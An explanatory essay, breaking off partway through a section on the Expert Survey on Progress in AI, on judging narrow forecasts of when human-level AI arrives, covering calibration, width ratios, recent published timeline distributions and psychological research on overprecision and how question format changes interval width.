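# Narrow forecasts about AI: telling expertise from overprecision

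## What a narrow AI forecast is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, most often the point at which machines do intellectual work as well as people. AI researchers give such forecasts in surveys, hobbyists and professionals give them on public forecasting sites, company executives give them in interviews, and a few small research groups build quantitative models to produce them. Governments and individuals use these forecasts to plan. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one, and the result is called a timeline distribution. Some distributions cover decades, while narrow ones cover only a few years. A narrow distribution may reflect knowledge that others lack, or it may reflect overprecision, the psychological term for giving distributions narrower than one's accuracy supports, and the two look the same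 when the forecast is published.

Suppose two forecasters, Marta and Joel, write down their views at the end of 2026. Both have a median of end-2036 for human-level AI, meaning each gives even odds that it comes before then. They differ in their 25th and 75th percentiles, the dates by which they give it a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving. Marta's are the end of 2034 and the middle of 2039, and Joel's are the end of 2031 and the end of 2046. Each gives even odds that it arrives between those two dates, a span of four and a half years for Marta and fifteen for Joel.

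The arrival date is only one observation, which may be a long time coming, and it will be surprisingly weak evidence about which of them knew more. Suppose both curves are lognormal, meaning bell-shaped when time is measured in multiples (half as long, twice as long) rather than in years added or subtracted. Marta then gave more probability than Joel to every date between late 2032 and late 2043, and Joel gave more to every date outside that range. If Marta's distribution is right, the arrival has about an 89% chance of falling in that range. If Joel's is right, the chance is still about 39%. A date inside the range therefore multiplies the odds in Marta's favour by only about 2.3, while a date outside it multiplies the odds in Joel's favour by about 5.

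Better evidence comes from a forecaster's record on many questions, which can be checked using intervals. An interval is a range that the forecaster gives a stated probability of containing the true value. The range between Marta's quartiles is a 50% interval, and an 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Suppose Marta has given 50% intervals on a hundred other AI questions that have since been resolved. Her hit rate is the share of those intervals that contain the true value. If 48 or 53 of them do, she is well calibrated at the 50% level, meaning that her stated probability roughly matches how often the true value falls inside her intervals. If only 30 do, she is poorly calibrated at that level, and an observer should hesitate before relying on her 2034 to 2039 interval.

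Suppose Joel's intervals also contain the truth about half the time, but are three times as long as Marta's. Then both forecasters are calibrated, but Marta is sharper. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome. In this case, the narrow forecaster really does know more. Sharpness alone proves nothing, since anyone can name a single month. Calibration doesn't prove much on its own either, because a forecaster can achieve it by answering every question from a table of historical averages, which tells nobody anything new.

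Marta's hit rate of 30 in 100 could mean that her intervals are too short or that they are in the wrong place. If the event came before her lower bound in 60 of her 70 misses, her intervals may be a sensible length but all sit too late. This is location error, where the centre of the distribution is in the wrong place, and shifting the distribution corrects it. If the misses fall about evenly on both sides, the distribution needs to be wider. Nobody can tell the two faults apart from a single question, which is a large part of the difficulty with AI timelines.

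### Width against distance

The number of years between quartiles is a poor way to compare forecasts, because uncertainty about a date usually grows with the distance to it. A simple model shows why. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up that AI gives programmers today at 2 times, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The model assumes that the speed-up minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady pace, every 5 months on Kokotajlo's median estimate. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

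The wait is proportional to the doubling time. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which shortens the wait to 15 months. A doubling time of 10 months lengthens it to 42 months. Uncertainty about the doubling time that shifts a 21-month forecast by half a year would therefore shift a 20-year forecast by about six years.

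A ratio handles this better than a difference. The width ratio is the number of years from the date of the forecast to its 75th percentile, divided by the number of years to its 25th. It is 12.5/8, or about 1.6, for Marta and 20/5, or 4, for Joel. A real example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts in spring 2026 gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their width ratio is 39/13, or 3.

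Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is a leading figure among people who expect powerful AI soon. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord that Forethought published in the first half of 2026, breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution at that time by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. That makes 28% by January 2029 and 76% by January 2037, which are close to his quartiles. These dates are eight years apart, against 26 for the LEAP experts, so in calendar years Kokotajlo looks about three times as sure as the panel. But the ratio of his upper quartile to his lower, counted in years from the forecast, was roughly 4, slightly wider than theirs. He expected the event much sooner than the panel did, but relative to how far away he thought it was, he didn't claim to know its date more exactly.

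No threshold separates a narrow ratio from a broad one, but 4.8 is a useful marker. It is the ratio for a forecaster who believes only that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does. If that chance is 5%, her quartiles fall 5.6 and 27 years away, and any other constant chance gives the same ratio. A forecaster whose ratio is well below 4.8 must believe that the yearly chance rises, perhaps because a trend is heading for a known level or an obstacle rules out the early years, and should be able to explain why. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, a constant yearly chance would have to be about 40% to match his forecast, so he presumably had a trend in mind.

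The ratio rises as time passes, even if forecasters become no less certain about the dates. If the LEAP experts repeated the same three dates in 2036, their ratio would be 29/3, or nearly 10. It is also unstable when the 25th percentile is only months away, since moving that date from six months to three doubles the ratio. And it doesn't measure whether the dates are right, so a forecast can have a reasonable width and still be decades off.

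### Timeline distributions now in print

The most recent large revision comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

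Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He and AI Futures publish 10th and 90th percentiles rather than quartiles, so their quartiles marked "about" in the table are interpolated on a lognormal scale. Ord's interpolated 25th percentile is just under six years away, which fits his separate estimate of about a 1 in 5 chance within five years.

| Forecast | Milestone | 25% by | Median | 75% by | Width ratio |
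|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 3 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same survey | AGI, if before 2100 | – | 2047 | – | – |
| Ord, first half of 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | about 2032 | 2038 | about 2063 | about 6 |
| Kokotajlo, first half of 2026 (Forethought) | TED-AI | about end of 2028 | 2030 | about end of 2036 | about 4 |
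| Kokotajlo, August 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Automated Coder | about spring 2027 | November 2027 | about late 2028 | about 3 |
| Lifland, August 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Automated Coder | about spring 2028 | January 2030 | about 2039 | about 8 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | TED-AI | before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | – | – |

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, also has a question on when AGI will arrive. Ord calls the community's distribution "very broad" and notes that it has the same shape as the others, with an early peak and a long tail to the right.

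Kokotajlo and Lifland, two colleagues who work from the same model, had ratios of about 3 and 8 in August. Much of the width in such forecasts comes from forecasters adjusting the model's output by judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their co-author Brendan Halstead explains that the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but that this "feels too confident", so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The November forecast has since superseded all three forecasts. Even the low end of its range, a 35% chance, puts the 25th percentile for TED-AI less than fourteen months away. With a ratio of 3, like that of the LEAP experts, the 75th percentile would then fall no later than spring 2030, so a forecast can cover a short span of dates and still have an ordinary ratio.

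The rows describe different events, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 is not a disagreement about when one event will happen. An Automated Coder only has to write software. The LEAP definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. (A footnote to the same post has a different wording, "top human performance on the vast majority" of such tasks.) Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Confidence about an earlier milestone also does not carry over to a later one. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people with long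 timelines doubt the step from automated AI research to TED-AI, which may depend on gathering data in fields outside AI.

A vague milestone also limits how narrow a forecast can sensibly be. Ord compares such milestones to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can be sure they have entered without knowing at which step. If fair-minded judges would disagree by two years about when AI became AGI, a forecast whose quartiles are six months apart is more precise than the term "AGI" allows.

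A forecast's conditions also matter, because they usually cut off the late part of its distribution. The median LEAP expert gives only an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If we treat the group's figures as one person's and include the missing 20%, the quartiles move to roughly 2042, 2058 and 2091, and the ratio rises from 3 to 4. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that a government slows it down. The published distributions are therefore too narrow as forecasts of when these systems will in fact appear, even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated on the question they chose to answer.

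The figures also go out of date quickly. Ord's essay reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. By 18 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel expected superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by 2030.

Some AI forecasts give the probability that an event, such as a catastrophe, will happen at all. They have no quartiles to compare, so the equivalent of a narrow distribution is a probability close to 0 or 1.

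## Overprecision and the evidence for it

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, and only one of them, overprecision, concerns the width of a distribution. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished them using a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her performance, and one who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group is overprecise.

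The same person can be underconfident in some of these ways and overconfident in others. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) describes someone who leaves an exam certain that she scored under 60% and came last, when she in fact scored 75%, about the class average. She underestimated her score and her rank, but she was still overprecise because she was too sure of her estimates. Similarly, a forecaster who says she is no better than her colleagues at predicting AI can still give far too narrow a timeline distribution.

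Overestimation and overplacement also depend on the difficulty of the task. On a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on an easy quiz both errors reverse. Overprecision hardly ever reverses. Some ways of asking produce less of it, but Moore and Healy found none that produced the opposite error. This persistence is the main reason to suspect narrow forecasts in general, so it matters how psychologists measured overprecision.

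### The interval experiments

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard ran the best-known early experiment in the late 1960s and published it in 1982. They asked students about quantities such as the number of eggs that the United States produced in a year. For each one, a student named a value so low that she saw only a 1% chance of the truth lying below it, and a value so high that she saw only a 1% chance of the truth lying above it. The two values make a 98% interval, which should miss about 20 times in 1,000. The students' intervals missed 426 times. Alpert and Raiffa then scored another group's answers, explained calibration at length and set new questions. The share of misses fell from 34% to 19%, which was a real improvement and still more than nine times too high. Their advice to the students, which Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*,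 reprint, was "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (Fractiles are percentiles by another name.)

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for intervals on numerical facts, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The truth again fell inside the intervals much less often than people said it would. Overconfidence was much smaller when people chose between two possible answers and stated how sure they were. Even without a general bias towards narrowness, a person whose intervals are too long on some questions and too short on others will miss too often. This variation explained some of the misses, but most came from intervals that were too short on average, in some cases only 40% of the length that calibration required.

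That 40% agrees with the usual summary of the field, that 90% intervals contain the truth less than half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval must extend 0.67 standard deviations either side of the centre to contain the truth half the time, and 1.64 to contain it 90% of the time. A person whose "90%" intervals contain the truth half the time is therefore giving intervals about 41% as wide as they should be.

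### Why the intervals come out short

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people set an interval by starting from a best guess and moving outwards, and that they stop too soon. If so, writing down the best guess first should make the interval even narrower, because the anchor is then explicit. Richard Block and David Harper tested this in 1991 and found that people who first wrote down their own guess were better calibrated. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore looks like a poor explanation of overprecision, though an anchor supplied by somebody else may still harm calibration.

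Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed in 2007 that people are reasonable statisticians working with tiny samples. Asked how many people live in a country, a person recalls a few similar countries and takes the spread among them as the spread of the possible answers. But a small sample usually understates the spread of the population it came from, and its average usually differs from the population's. Suppose someone recalls four cases from a bell-shaped population and builds a 90% interval from their average and standard deviation as if these were exact. The interval will contain the next case only about 71% of the time. The error in the average would by itself lower the hit rate to about 86%, and the understated spread accounts for the rest of the drop.

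This account predicts that overprecision will mostly disappear when the experimenter supplies the range and the person supplies only its probability, because a share is much easier to estimate from a small sample than a spread is. For example, the fraction of remembered countries with between 20 and 40 million people is right on average, however few countries one remembers. The account also predicts that learning more will help little, since the number of cases a person can hold in mind at once stays small. It fits timeline forecasts loosely at best, because no one can recall past arrivals of human-level AI. Forecasters would have to recall earlier technologies or earlier stretches of a trend instead.

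Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995) started from what people want from an estimate. In one of their examples, the American federal government spent $22.5 billion on education in 1987, one judge had estimated $18–20 billion, and another had estimated $20–40 billion. Most people preferred the estimate of $18–20 billion, although it was wrong and the other was right. Yaniv and Foster described this taste with a loss, where lower is better:

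L = |t − m| / g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the interval and g is its width. The constant α sets how much the listener cares about informativeness. With these two judges, the narrow but wrong estimate scores better when α is above about 0.6.

A forecaster who expects her listeners to judge her by this rule minimizes her expected loss by setting the width of her interval to the average size of her errors divided by α. If her errors are bell-shaped, her intervals will contain the truth about 49% of the time with an α of 0.6, and about 31% with an α of 1. The confidence level the experimenter asked for does not enter the calculation. If this account is right, people should give intervals of much the same width whether they are asked for 50% or 99% intervals, they should know privately that many of their intervals will miss, and they should do better on tasks that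 do not reward a narrow answer.

### Is the interval question to blame?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have developed the idea into a case against the usual reading of the interval experiments, in which people are irrationally sure of themselves. They hold that people who face an uncertain question usually offer a guess, and that a good guess balances being true against ruling things out. A false guess is worth nothing. A true one is worth J raised to the power q, where q is the share of the possible answers that the guess excludes, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the speaker values informativeness. (Under Yaniv and Foster's loss, by contrast, it can pay to give an interval that one knows to be wrong.)

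Dorst and Mandelkern's example is a mayoral election in which Joe has a 45% chance, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe will win" excludes two of the three outcomes and has an expected value of 0.45 × J^(2/3). "Joe or Don will win" excludes one and has an expected value of 0.8 × J^(1/3). The first answer has the higher expected value once J exceeds about 6, which doesn't seem outlandish, since "Joe" is a natural reply to the question of who will win. If the question is instead which interval contains the population of the United Kingdom, in steps of ten million up to a hundred million, "60 to 80 million" excludes eight of the ten possible answers and "50 to 100 million" only five, so the wish to be informative favours a narrower interval. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people who had perfectly calibrated underlying probabilities and answered with guesses of this kind. The simulated people's intervals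 became overprecise once J reached 3 or 4.

Several odd results fit this view. In one experiment, people's 99% intervals were not significantly wider than their 75% intervals. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. If they meant "90%", they should have said nine, but the average answer was six. When experimenters asked for 80% intervals in a single step, the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time. When they asked separately for a value that was probably too low and one that was probably too high, the intervals contained it 57% of the time. The separate questions don't reward narrowness, because "95% sure it is at least 50 million" is no vaguer than "95% sure it is at least 60 million".

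One can object that a person who is asked for a 90% interval and gives something closer to a 60% one has made a mistake, even if the habit behind it is sensible. Dorst replies that experimenters have seldom paid people in a way that rewards honest intervals. Paying for a 90% hit rate doesn't reward them, because a participant can give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is sure to be wrong. Dorst also argues that calibrated intervals would be close to useless in daily life, since people would have to widen their instinctive answers by a factor of somewhere between 5 and 17. A dinner guest, for example, would say she'll arrive between five and eight. This is a fair defence of everyday estimates, but it is much less help to someone who plans around a published 90% interval, because that reader will be surprised just as often whether the forecaster was irrational or trying to be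 helpful.

If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, overprecision should shrink or vanish on tasks where people don't have to name an interval. Soll, Palley and colleagues have run the best test of this. In their first experiment, 594 people were asked about a random person, home or day from an American city. They divided probability among 7 to 12 ready-made ranges of a quantity such as commuting time or household income. The researchers paid more for more accurate probabilities, using a formula under which honest answers earn the most. Although nobody had to name an interval, the probabilities people gave to the ranges they favoured were on average about 10 percentage points too high.

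Their third experiment shows where the excess comes from. They asked 960 people who had passed a short mathematics quiz about five ranges of commuting times at a time. One group estimated what share of a city's residents fell into the most common range, whichever it was. They said 42% on average, and the true figure was 41%. The other group picked the range they thought most common and gave the chance that a random resident would fall into it. They said 41%, and the true figure was 28%. So people had a good idea of how tightly commuting times bunch together, but they left out the chance that they had picked the wrong range. Someone who is 60% sure of having picked the most common range, with about 15% of residents in each alternative, should say roughly 31%.

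When the researchers asked people how sure they were of their choice, those who felt unsure lowered their probabilities. But people who felt very sure gave their chosen range a higher probability than others gave to whichever range was largest, which no amount of certainty can justify. Soll and colleagues think that people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Likewise, someone forecasting AI timelines may have a fair idea of how much progress varies around a trend and still give too narrow a distribution, because she hasn't allowed for having picked the wrong trend.

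The gap between 41% and 28% doesn't rule out the small-sample account. A person who remembers four commuters will choose the range that contains the most of those four, and will therefore tend to overstate its share.

Results from other tasks are more mixed. Prims and Moore asked 183 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and then to spread probability over the scores that another participant might have got. Their distributions had a variance of 2.8 in an easy version of the task and 3.4 in a hard one, while the real variances were 1.1 and 1.2. This looks like the opposite of overprecision, but Soll and colleagues explain that a distribution may be wider than the real spread of outcomes and still be too narrow because its centre is in the wrong place. Don Moore and two colleagues had seen this in 2015 with a Galton board, a machine in which balls bounce through rows of pegs into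 bins. People thought the balls would scatter more widely than they did, and their intervals still missed too often.

Albert Mannes and Don Moore studied overprecision without using probabilities. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that the more confident their participants were, the less they adjusted their estimates in response to feedback on their accuracy and to the consequences of being wrong. If guessing too high is worse than guessing too low, a person should lower her guess, and she should lower it further the less she knows. Someone who lowers it too little is acting with more certainty than her knowledge justifies, even if she never states a probability.

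Dorst and Mandelkern seem to be right about the size of the effect, but they don't seem to have explained all of it away. When people are asked for an interval, their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 or 40 points. When they are asked for probabilities over fixed ranges and paid for honesty, the gap is nearer 10 points, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Changes to the question can shrink the gap further, but the overprecision that remains when people give probabilities instead of intervals is the part to worry about in a forecaster who has taken care over her distribution.

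### Professionals who forecast repeatedly

Most of these experiments asked students or online volunteers questions they had no particular knowledge about. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a much better comparison for AI forecasters because its members forecast the American economy for a living. It has run since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now conducts it every quarter. For growth and inflation, members assign probabilities to preset ranges, so the format itself doesn't lead them to give narrow intervals.

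Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The forecasters had long experience and regular feedback, but according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), they had 53% confidence in their accuracy and were correct 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

Overconfidence in the survey varies with how far ahead the forecasts look, which a single figure for the whole survey doesn't show. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, studied the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with two colleagues, and he describes the results in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). They divided each forecast's squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated, a ratio that should average one. For forecasts between one and two years ahead it was between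 two and four, so the forecasters' standard deviations were too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below one, so the forecasters were somewhat too cautious. These estimates are rough. For growth, the excess is statistically clear only at horizons of more than six quarters, and for inflation the margin of error includes one at every horizon. The degree of overconfidence also changes a good deal if one fits a standard curve to the forecasters' answers, as most researchers do.

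In a second post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro examined whether forecasters' stated uncertainty tracks their accuracy. It does for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Forecasters also differ widely in how sure they are. For growth in the following year, the most confident give standard deviations below one percentage point in most years, while the least confident often give more than two. At long range, these differences help little in predicting whose forecasts will be closer.

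Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, looked for a cause of these biases in how professional forecasters revise their forecasts. They separated the part of each revision that public news can explain from the part it can't, and concluded that forecasters overrate their private information. Employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased models are in a comparable position. Their private information may be excellent, but they may still give it too much weight.

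Other professionals also seem to give ranges that are too narrow. Moore's *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* describes a study in which the finance researchers Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers for 80% ranges for the return on the American stock market. The actual return fell within those ranges only about a third of the time. Dorst and Mandelkern's argument applies fully here, because the researchers asked for ranges and finance chiefs are used to giving numbers that other people can act on.

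*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey from a case closer to AI, because the event was new and the experts had little feedback to learn from. Experts gave 75% intervals for four quantities, such as the number of deaths by the end of the year, and on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. People without expertise did worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. But the low hit rate is weaker evidence of overly narrow intervals than it seems, because all the experts were forecasting one pandemic. Deaths and infections were both well above what most of them expected, so one shared misjudgement could explain most of the misses. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts' forecasts had been too high.

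*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), an interdisciplinary review that covers much more of this literature, finds no single answer to its question, partly because researchers define experts by years of experience, scores on knowledge tests or job titles. Experts defined by experience or job title tend to overestimate themselves. Results are mixed for experts defined by knowledge, and the few studies of how experts rank themselves find that they tend to place themselves too low. Overprecision is the only form of overconfidence that appears under every definition of expertise, which the reviewers attribute to its appearing in nearly everybody. Comparisons of experts with novices, such as the one by Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv, support this explanation.

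Some forecasters are exceptions, and they get regular practice and feedback. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* gives the usual reason, which is that they forecast all the time with the help of computer models and regularly find out how they did. Moore and Swift (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of political events over three years. Confidence roughly matched accuracy, though the forecasters were overconfident by about 3%, mostly on the forecasts they were surest of. Training combined with teamwork reduced this to 1%. Prims and Moore note that plentiful practice with prompt, clear feedback reduces every form of overconfidence, but that people rarely get it.

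### A starting presumption about AI forecasters

A person who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI is predicting a one-time event years ahead, and will get no decisive feedback on her accuracy until it happens. Professional economists and epidemiologists gave distributions that were too narrow under these conditions, which are very different from those of weather forecasters. So it is reasonable to presume that a timeline distribution is narrower than its author's knowledge supports, even if the author is an expert. This presumption should be stronger for a range offered in an interview, where listeners reward a crisp answer, than for a distribution built up year by year. Dario Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" may be closer to a guess in Dorst and Mandelkern's sense than to a 95% probability.

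It is harder to say how much wider the distribution should be, because no one has measured the right correction for AI timelines. Marta, the narrower of the two imaginary forecasters, had quartiles 8 and 12.5 years away and a median of 10. If she were as overprecise as the worst of the economists' long-range forecasts, her spread would need doubling, and her quartiles would move to about 6.4 and 15.6 years, or spring 2033 and summer 2042. Her width ratio would go from 1.6 to 2.4. The same correction would take the LEAP experts' ratio from 3 to 9, which few people would accept as a description of what those experts know. A fixed correction would also be unfair to forecasters who have already adjusted, as Brendan Halstead did when he used his judgement to lower his model's probabilities.

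Correcting Marta's quartiles for overprecision gives her more probability before 2034 as well as after 2039, so overprecision is no argument for long timelines. A critic who thinks Marta expects AI too soon is claiming a location error, and has to show it with evidence about AI. The pandemic forecasts are a warning that experts who share the same information can all miss on the same side.

These results also don't identify which forecasters are overprecise, because they are averages over groups and individual scores are unreliable. Li (2024) finds that different measures of a person's precision correlate less than they should if they all captured one trait. In Prims and Moore's studies, older people were more precise when they spread probability over ranges, but not when they gave intervals. A psychologist who tested Joel's confidence about strangers' weights would therefore learn little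 about whether his AI timeline is overprecise.

The width of a forecast is a poor guide to knowledge for another reason. In Soll and colleagues' first experiment, some participants learned the median of the distribution they were estimating, such as the typical household income in Cleveland. They were better calibrated than the others because they placed their distributions more accurately, but their distributions were no narrower. Marta's shorter interval is therefore weak evidence that she knows more than Joel. Her record on other questions would be stronger evidence, although no question in a three-year tournament could test forecasts as far ahead as 2036.

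## How the way of asking changes the width

Marta gave late 2034 and mid-2039 as her quartiles, but she might have named other dates if she had been asked in a different way, even with the same beliefs about AI. Psychologists have compared several ways of asking, and some raise hit rates by more than 20 percentage points.

### Ranges, bounds and bins

People are usually asked for a single range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, but they pay surprisingly little attention to the level. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that ranges were about equally wide whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. Some people who had given 90% ranges said they were actually 50% confident in them or less, and the ranges contained the true value even less often than that.

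If people give nearly the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, then whether the range is too narrow depends largely on that level. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. This is mildly encouraging for timelines given as quartiles, which form a 50% interval. But the 50% intervals given by Alpert and Raiffa's students were too narrow, containing the truth only about a third of the time.

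The label also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Suppose someone would answer "5 to 20 years" whatever confidence level she was asked for. If the interviewer asks for quartiles, her width ratio is 4. If the interviewer asks for the 10th and 90th percentiles, and an analyst then derives her quartiles from a lognormal curve, the ratio is about 2.1. Ord and the AI Futures forecasters publish 10th and 90th percentiles, so they may look narrower than if they had been asked for quartiles.

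Another approach is to ask for each bound separately, first a value that is 95% likely to be too low and then one that is 95% likely to be too high. Teigen and Jørgensen found that separate "more than" and "less than" questions widened people's ranges. In the experiment with 80% intervals described earlier, separate bounds raised the hit rate from 39% to 57%. But the hit rate doesn't always improve. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), ranges built from separate bounds averaged 33 degrees Fahrenheit wide, against 24 for single ranges, but contained the true temperature exactly as often. A few people had given extremely wide ranges, which raised the average width without improving anyone else's hit rate.

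Results improve more when people judge a range instead of making one. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), Hansson, Juslin and Winman had 20 students give 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 students saw those ranges and judged the probability that each contained the true figure. The judges' probabilities were only about 10 percentage points too high, while the students who made the ranges were significantly more overconfident. When the judges then made ranges of their own, they did about as badly as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), by the same three psychologists, reports two later experiments in which judging the ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence.

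They also turned this into a procedure in which a computer shows a range, the person judges its probability, and the computer widens or narrows the range until that probability reaches the target. The final ranges were less overprecise, but as Haran and colleagues point out, people went back to narrow ranges as soon as someone asked them for a range directly. An interviewer can more simply ask Marta how likely her "90% range" is to contain the truth. If she answers 60%, it is better labeled a 60% range.

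Haran and colleagues favoured a fourth method. They showed people every possible answer, divided into bins, and asked for the probability of each bin, with the total fixed at 100%. From these probabilities they calculated a compact 90% range for each person and compared it with the 90% ranges people gave directly.

| What people estimated | Single range | Separate bounds | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
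| High temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, a month ahead | 29% | – | 74% |
| Years in which 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 54% | – | 77% |

All the figures are hit rates, and a calibrated group would score 90%. The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone in Pittsburgh was forecasting nearly the same temperature, so the hit rate depended heavily on how the weather turned out, and in Washington only 24 people gave a single range. The experiment on presidents had 334 participants and 16 questions, with answers spread across the century. Using bins in that experiment doubled the average width of the ranges, from 18 years to 36, but the hit rate was still below 90%. Soll and colleagues also found that people who give a full distribution are still overconfident.

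The size of the bins matters as well. In the Washington experiment, some people saw ten bins and others saw twenty, each half as wide. To cover the same span of temperatures, the second group would have had to fill twice as many bins, but the average rose only from 4.2 to 6.4, so the span they thought possible was about a quarter narrower. A forecaster who assigns probabilities to decades will therefore probably give a wider timeline than one who assigns them to single years.

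*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) tests whether filling in bins makes people less sure of themselves or only widens their distributions. People may put a little probability in every bin because the task seems to call for it, even when they think some of the outcomes are impossible. Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess, such as the number of points a football team would score. Some of them then filled in bins. Finally, everyone said how likely their guess was to be within, for instance, 5 points of the result. Over ten experiments, filling in bins sometimes made no difference and usually made people more confident, the opposite of what Hu and Simmons had expected. They also could not reproduce Haran and colleagues' finding that people gave wider direct ranges after practising with bins.

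In one of their experiments, people could take 20 cents or bet on their guess for a chance at 40 cents, a bet worth making only if they were more than 50% sure. Willingness to bet had a correlation of 0.28 with stated confidence, but its correlation with the width of people's ranges was close to zero (−0.05 for direct ranges and −0.11 for those from bins). People with wide ranges were almost as ready to bet as people with narrow ones.

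Someone who plans around a forecast should still prefer bins, because they produce ranges that contain the truth more often. But bins can hide overprecision as well as reduce it. If Joel's fifteen-year span came from a form with a box for every decade, it would be poor evidence that he is less confident than Marta.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that each milestone would be feasible within fixed numbers of years, for example 10, 20 and 40.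 This is close to the laboratory contrast between asking people to produce a range and asking them to judge one.

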